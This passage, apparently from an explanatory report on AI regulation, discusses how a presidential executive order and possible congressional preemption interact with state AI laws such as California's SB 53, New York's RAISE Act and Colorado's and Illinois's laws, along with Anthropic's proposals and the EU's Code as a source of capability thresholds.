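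An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the laws on hiring stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. As of 30 November 2026, Congress had not decided whether to override them. That day, Amodei proposed a federal law that would let states set stricter rules in most areas.

Federal preemption could remove either kind of restriction. Trump's order singled out for criticism Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is a use rule. It also told officials to leave state child safety laws, which are mostly use rules too, out of the proposed preemption. Anthropic's June proposal could have displaced much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but left Illinois free to regulate hiring. If Congress preempted state rules on models without passing its own, the EU's Code would be the main legal source of capability thresholds for American developers, and it would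 bind only those that sell in Europe.
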